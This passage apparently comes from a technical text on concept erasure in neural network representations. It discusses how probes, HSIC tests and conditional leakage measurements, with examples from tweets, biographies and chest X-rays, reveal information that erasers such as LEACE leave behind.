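No nonlinear counterpart to the equal-means theorem can be checked by comparing a few averages, so researchers test nonlinear erasers by trying several probes. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the original representation from that output and the concept label. Their main probe is a network with five hidden layers. They train it three times from different random weights and report the highest accuracy, so that one failed training run is not mistaken for erasure. But they also train each eraser five times and report only the run with the best trade-off between leakage and task accuracy, which favours the eraser.

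The researchers then tried three other probes on erased BERT representations of tweets: a four-layer network, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the closest training examples. The tweets are labelled as African-American or Standard American English, which the researchers use as a proxy for race.

| Data and erased concept | Majority share | Network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
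|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

One family of probes is not enough, as the second row shows. The network found a leak of less than three points, but the nearest-neighbour classifier found seven.

In the third row, all three probes score within a point of the majority share. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy is insensitive to weak leaks when the classes are unequal. A leak as large as the running example's, which gives 57.8% accuracy on balanced classes, would raise accuracy by only 0.7 points here.

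Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe. They used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether examples with similar representations tend to share a label, and compared its value with the values they got after shuffling the labels. With suitable similarity functions, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. On the sentiment tweets, the test rejected independence in none of 20 subsamples of 1,000 examples, but in 10 of 20 subsamples of 5,000. At the 5% level they used, chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20. The eraser had therefore left some dependence, although the probes' accuracy was near the majority share.

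Probes can also agree because they miss the same information as each other or as the eraser. Simai and colleagues trained their eraser to minimise HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, and their support vector machine uses the same type of kernel, so its low score is not fully independent evidence of erasure. Akbari and colleagues make a related point about older nonlinear erasers that map representations into a kernel's feature space and erase the concept linearly there. Such an eraser protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space, so a nonlinear classifier in the same space may still recover the concept.

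A fresh probe can miss information that a simple transformation would make readable. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, an existing method that edits representations by matching the mean and covariance of one class to those of the other. Fresh probes classified toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy. When the researchers applied the inverse of the edit, fresh probes reached 84.9%. The inverse adds no information about the concept, so the first probes must have missed some that was already there.

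Agreement among several well-trained probe families therefore makes a large, easily learned leak unlikely, but it cannot establish independence. The linear probe is still necessary when testing a nonlinear eraser. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) choose a projection that makes the classes' entire distributions as similar as possible. They note that this objective does not explicitly align the class means, so the result may fail a linear test. For this reason, one version of their method applies LEACE first.

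### A concept hidden behind another label

An erased representation can be completely independent of the concept and still reveal it to someone who has other information. Suppose the concept and a second label are independent fair coin tosses, and the erased representation is their exclusive-or, a single bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Half of the examples with each bit value have the concept, so no probe of any kind can beat 50% accuracy. But anyone who also knows the second label can recover the concept, which equals the bit when that label is 0 and is the opposite of the bit when it is 1.

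*Conditional leakage* is information about the concept that remains among examples with the same second label. He and colleagues distinguish it from *imputation*, guessing the concept from the second label alone. In their chest X-rays, the concept is a chest tube and the second label is a collapsed lung, the diagnosis for which the hospital shares the data. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

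The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube well. For two binary labels, the AUROC from imputation is

ceiling = 0.5 + |π₁ − π₀| / 2

where π₁ is the share of images with a tube that show a collapsed lung, and π₀ is the same share for images without a tube. Here the ceiling is 0.886. If the representation discloses nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can exceed this value, with or without the diagnosis.

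After LEACE, the X-rays passed two common tests.

| Test after LEACE | AUROC for the chest tube |
|---|---|
| Linear probe trained and scored on the eraser's data | exactly 0.5 |
| Attacker who sees only the erased representation | 0.804 |
| Diagnosis alone (the ceiling) | 0.886 |
| Attacker who also knows the diagnosis, scored among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797) |

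The first result was guaranteed. The last row shows that the representations contain information beyond the diagnosis, since imputation cannot distinguish patients who have the same diagnosis. The interval is also well above the 0.5785 noise level from shuffled labels. Comparing only the second result with the ceiling might suggest that there is no such information, because the second result is below the ceiling.

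The pooled score did not show the leak because, in about 80% of the pairs of one image with a tube and one without, the images also differ in diagnosis, and LEACE had made the attacker worse at ranking those pairs. The attacker could still tell the images apart in the other 20%, but those pairs had little influence on the pooled score.

### Why erasing from everyone can leave a leak in each group

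He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable for a linear eraser if the two labels are associated and the data must remain useful for the diagnosis. Given the 88% and 11% shares, a linear score that reflects only the diagnosis and averages one unit higher for patients with a collapsed lung would average 0.77 units higher for images with a tube. LEACE forces that difference to zero. If the score still separates the diagnoses after erasure, its average must differ between images with and without a tube within at least one diagnosis.

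The conflict would remain even with a stronger eraser. The researchers also prove that if a representation is fully independent of the tube but still contains information about the diagnosis, it must contain information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

The proposed alternative is the variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis and leaves the association between the two labels intact. A linear classifier's AUROC for the collapsed lung was 0.907 before erasure, 0.865 after the variant and 0.731 after ordinary LEACE. Conditional leakage was almost the same, at 0.767 and 0.771. But the attacker who saw only the representation scored 0.857 after the variant and 0.804 after LEACE, so the variant would have looked worse in a pooled test.

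Another defence increased the leakage. With one encoder, the network attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.803 on unedited data to 0.946. The defence subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, and it needs the tube label of every image it edits. Most of that difference can come from the diagnosis, so the defence may subtract too much from images with the same diagnosis.

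The choice between pooled and conditional scores matters most when the labels are strongly associated. Most of the CelebA pairs are only weakly associated, and the two scores differed by about 0.003 on average.

### Fitting and scoring probes within groups

A *stratum* is the set of examples that share a value of the second label. A conditional test can use the same three samples as before.

1. Choose a second label that an attacker could know or predict, such as the task for which the data are shared. Compute the ceiling from that label alone.
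2. Train a separate probe in each stratum of the probe-fitting sample, or train one probe that receives the second label as an additional input.
3. Compute AUROC separately in each stratum of the test sample.
4. Average the results, weighting each stratum by its number of positive-negative pairs, and report the separate values too. A leak in one stratum can disappear in the average.

A linear probe can give different results under the two options in step 2. In the exclusive-or example, separate probes for each stratum would identify the concept perfectly. A single logistic regression that receives the bit and the second label would learn nothing, because a bit of 1 indicates the concept in one stratum and its absence in the other. He and colleagues trained a single model with the diagnosis as an input, so their linear attacker could use only one direction for both strata. Their network could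 combine the diagnosis with the representation more flexibly.

Choosing the probe also requires enough validation data in each stratum. In the X-ray study, only one to nine validation images per fold showed a tube but no collapsed lung. The researchers therefore chose between the linear attacker and the network by their pooled scores, and sometimes ended up with the worse attacker for the conditional test. With two of the encoders, the chosen attackers had conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, while the network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

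Small strata also make erasure less accurate. An eraser that works within strata must estimate a separate class-mean difference in each one, so the residual formula applies to each stratum's own sample. The counts below come from the proportions of the five-fold split.

| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser-fitting images | 9,200 | 1,800 |
| Of these, with a chest tube | 98 | 720 |
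| Squared residual from the formula | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Linear attacker's AUROC after the variant | 0.651 | 0.594 |

The first stratum has five times as many images but a much larger residual, because the mean of the 98 images with a tube is so uncertain. The formula gives only an upper limit for this stratum, and the attackers had few images to learn the residual from.

More data would mainly remove the linear part of the leak. In the refitting check described earlier, the linear attacker's performance fell to about chance after the variant, but the network's conditional AUROC was still 0.655. Hiding the tube from nonlinear attackers would require a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, or restrictions on who can obtain the data.

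### A correlated attribute

A probe that scores above chance may be partly using features that correlate with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that this makes a probe's accuracy poor evidence about the concept. Even in a setup that made it as easy as possible to learn only the concept's own features, the trained probe still gave weight to other features. This limits any method that relies on the probe to identify or remove the concept.

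A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose one dimension carries gender and the other carries profession, which has two values and matches gender for 80% of people. In each dimension, the group means are 2 apart and the noise has variance one. A least-squares probe for gender gives the profession dimension a weight about 37% as large as the gender dimension's, because profession helps predict gender. If an eraser deletes exactly the gender dimension, a refitted probe still predicts gender with 70.5% accuracy from the profession dimension alone.

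INLP's first author has acknowledged that the method relies on correlation rather than causation, and that one can construct cases where it finds a subspace substantially different from the true one. The author replies that the methods still work in practice and that the subspace's robustness can be quantified.

Both positions can be right because they concern different uses of a probe. For privacy, the 70.5% is a real leak, since an attacker who infers gender through profession has still inferred it. But the same score could lead to a false conclusion about how the network represents gender, because the probe may be relying on profession. Lowering a probe's accuracy does not answer that objection, since deleting correlated features lowers it too.

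The conditional test can separate the two explanations if the correlated attribute has a label. In the example, a gender probe scored among people with the same profession would have an AUROC of 0.5, showing that profession accounted for all of the probe's advantage over chance. In a real dataset, an unlabelled attribute could still explain a probe's success.

Pont and Garth offer another measure. Their *interference* score erases one concept with LEACE and records how much less predictable another becomes:

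interference = 1 − (score after erasure) / (score before erasure)

The score here is how much lower the probe's loss is than that of the best constant prediction. High interference means that the two concepts rely on shared information, but not necessarily that one is only a stand-in for the other. With both dimensions of the example intact, erasing profession with LEACE would reduce the squared-error score for gender by 63%, while deleting only the profession dimension would reduce it by 9%. LEACE lowers the score more because it removes everything that linearly predicts profession, including part of the gender dimension.

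A correlated attribute can also limit how much of a concept can be erased in practice. In the toxicity experiment, Simai and colleagues grouped prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes refitted after their own edit still predicted toxicity with 77.1% accuracy. Topic could account for much of that accuracy, and removing its contribution would remove information about what the prompt discusses.

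### Information a network contains and information it uses

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended concept shows only that the information can be decoded. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) measured a property's importance for BERT's word predictions by removing the property, as in the part-of-speech experiment described earlier, and found that this importance was not correlated with a probe's performance on the property.

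This before-and-after test is the right one for finding out whether the network uses a concept, provided the researcher compares the effect of erasing the concept with that of removing random directions. If erasing the concept has a larger effect, that is evidence that the network relies on something the eraser removed, though not necessarily the concept itself. In the gender and profession example, applying LEACE to gender would also remove some information about profession, and losing that information could change the network's behaviour.

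If erasing a concept doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may not use the concept, or its later layers may recover it from nonlinear information that LEACE left behind. In the X-ray study, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs by 0.176, but that of a small nonlinear network by only 0.021. The small network's diagnosis score also ranked images by chest-tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear classifier. A language model's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may also be able to compensate for the erasure.

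A language model can also recover an erased concept from other words. Simai and colleagues note that later attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, partly undo an edit made at only one position. They therefore edited the representation just before the layer that assigns probabilities to the next word. In Llama-2-7B, they changed, rather than erased, the gender encoded in representations of biographies. The model then gave more probability to words of the new gender than to words of the original one in 99.2% of cases. The edit also lowered a probe's accuracy on profession from 56.2% to 49.5%, so it affected more than gender.
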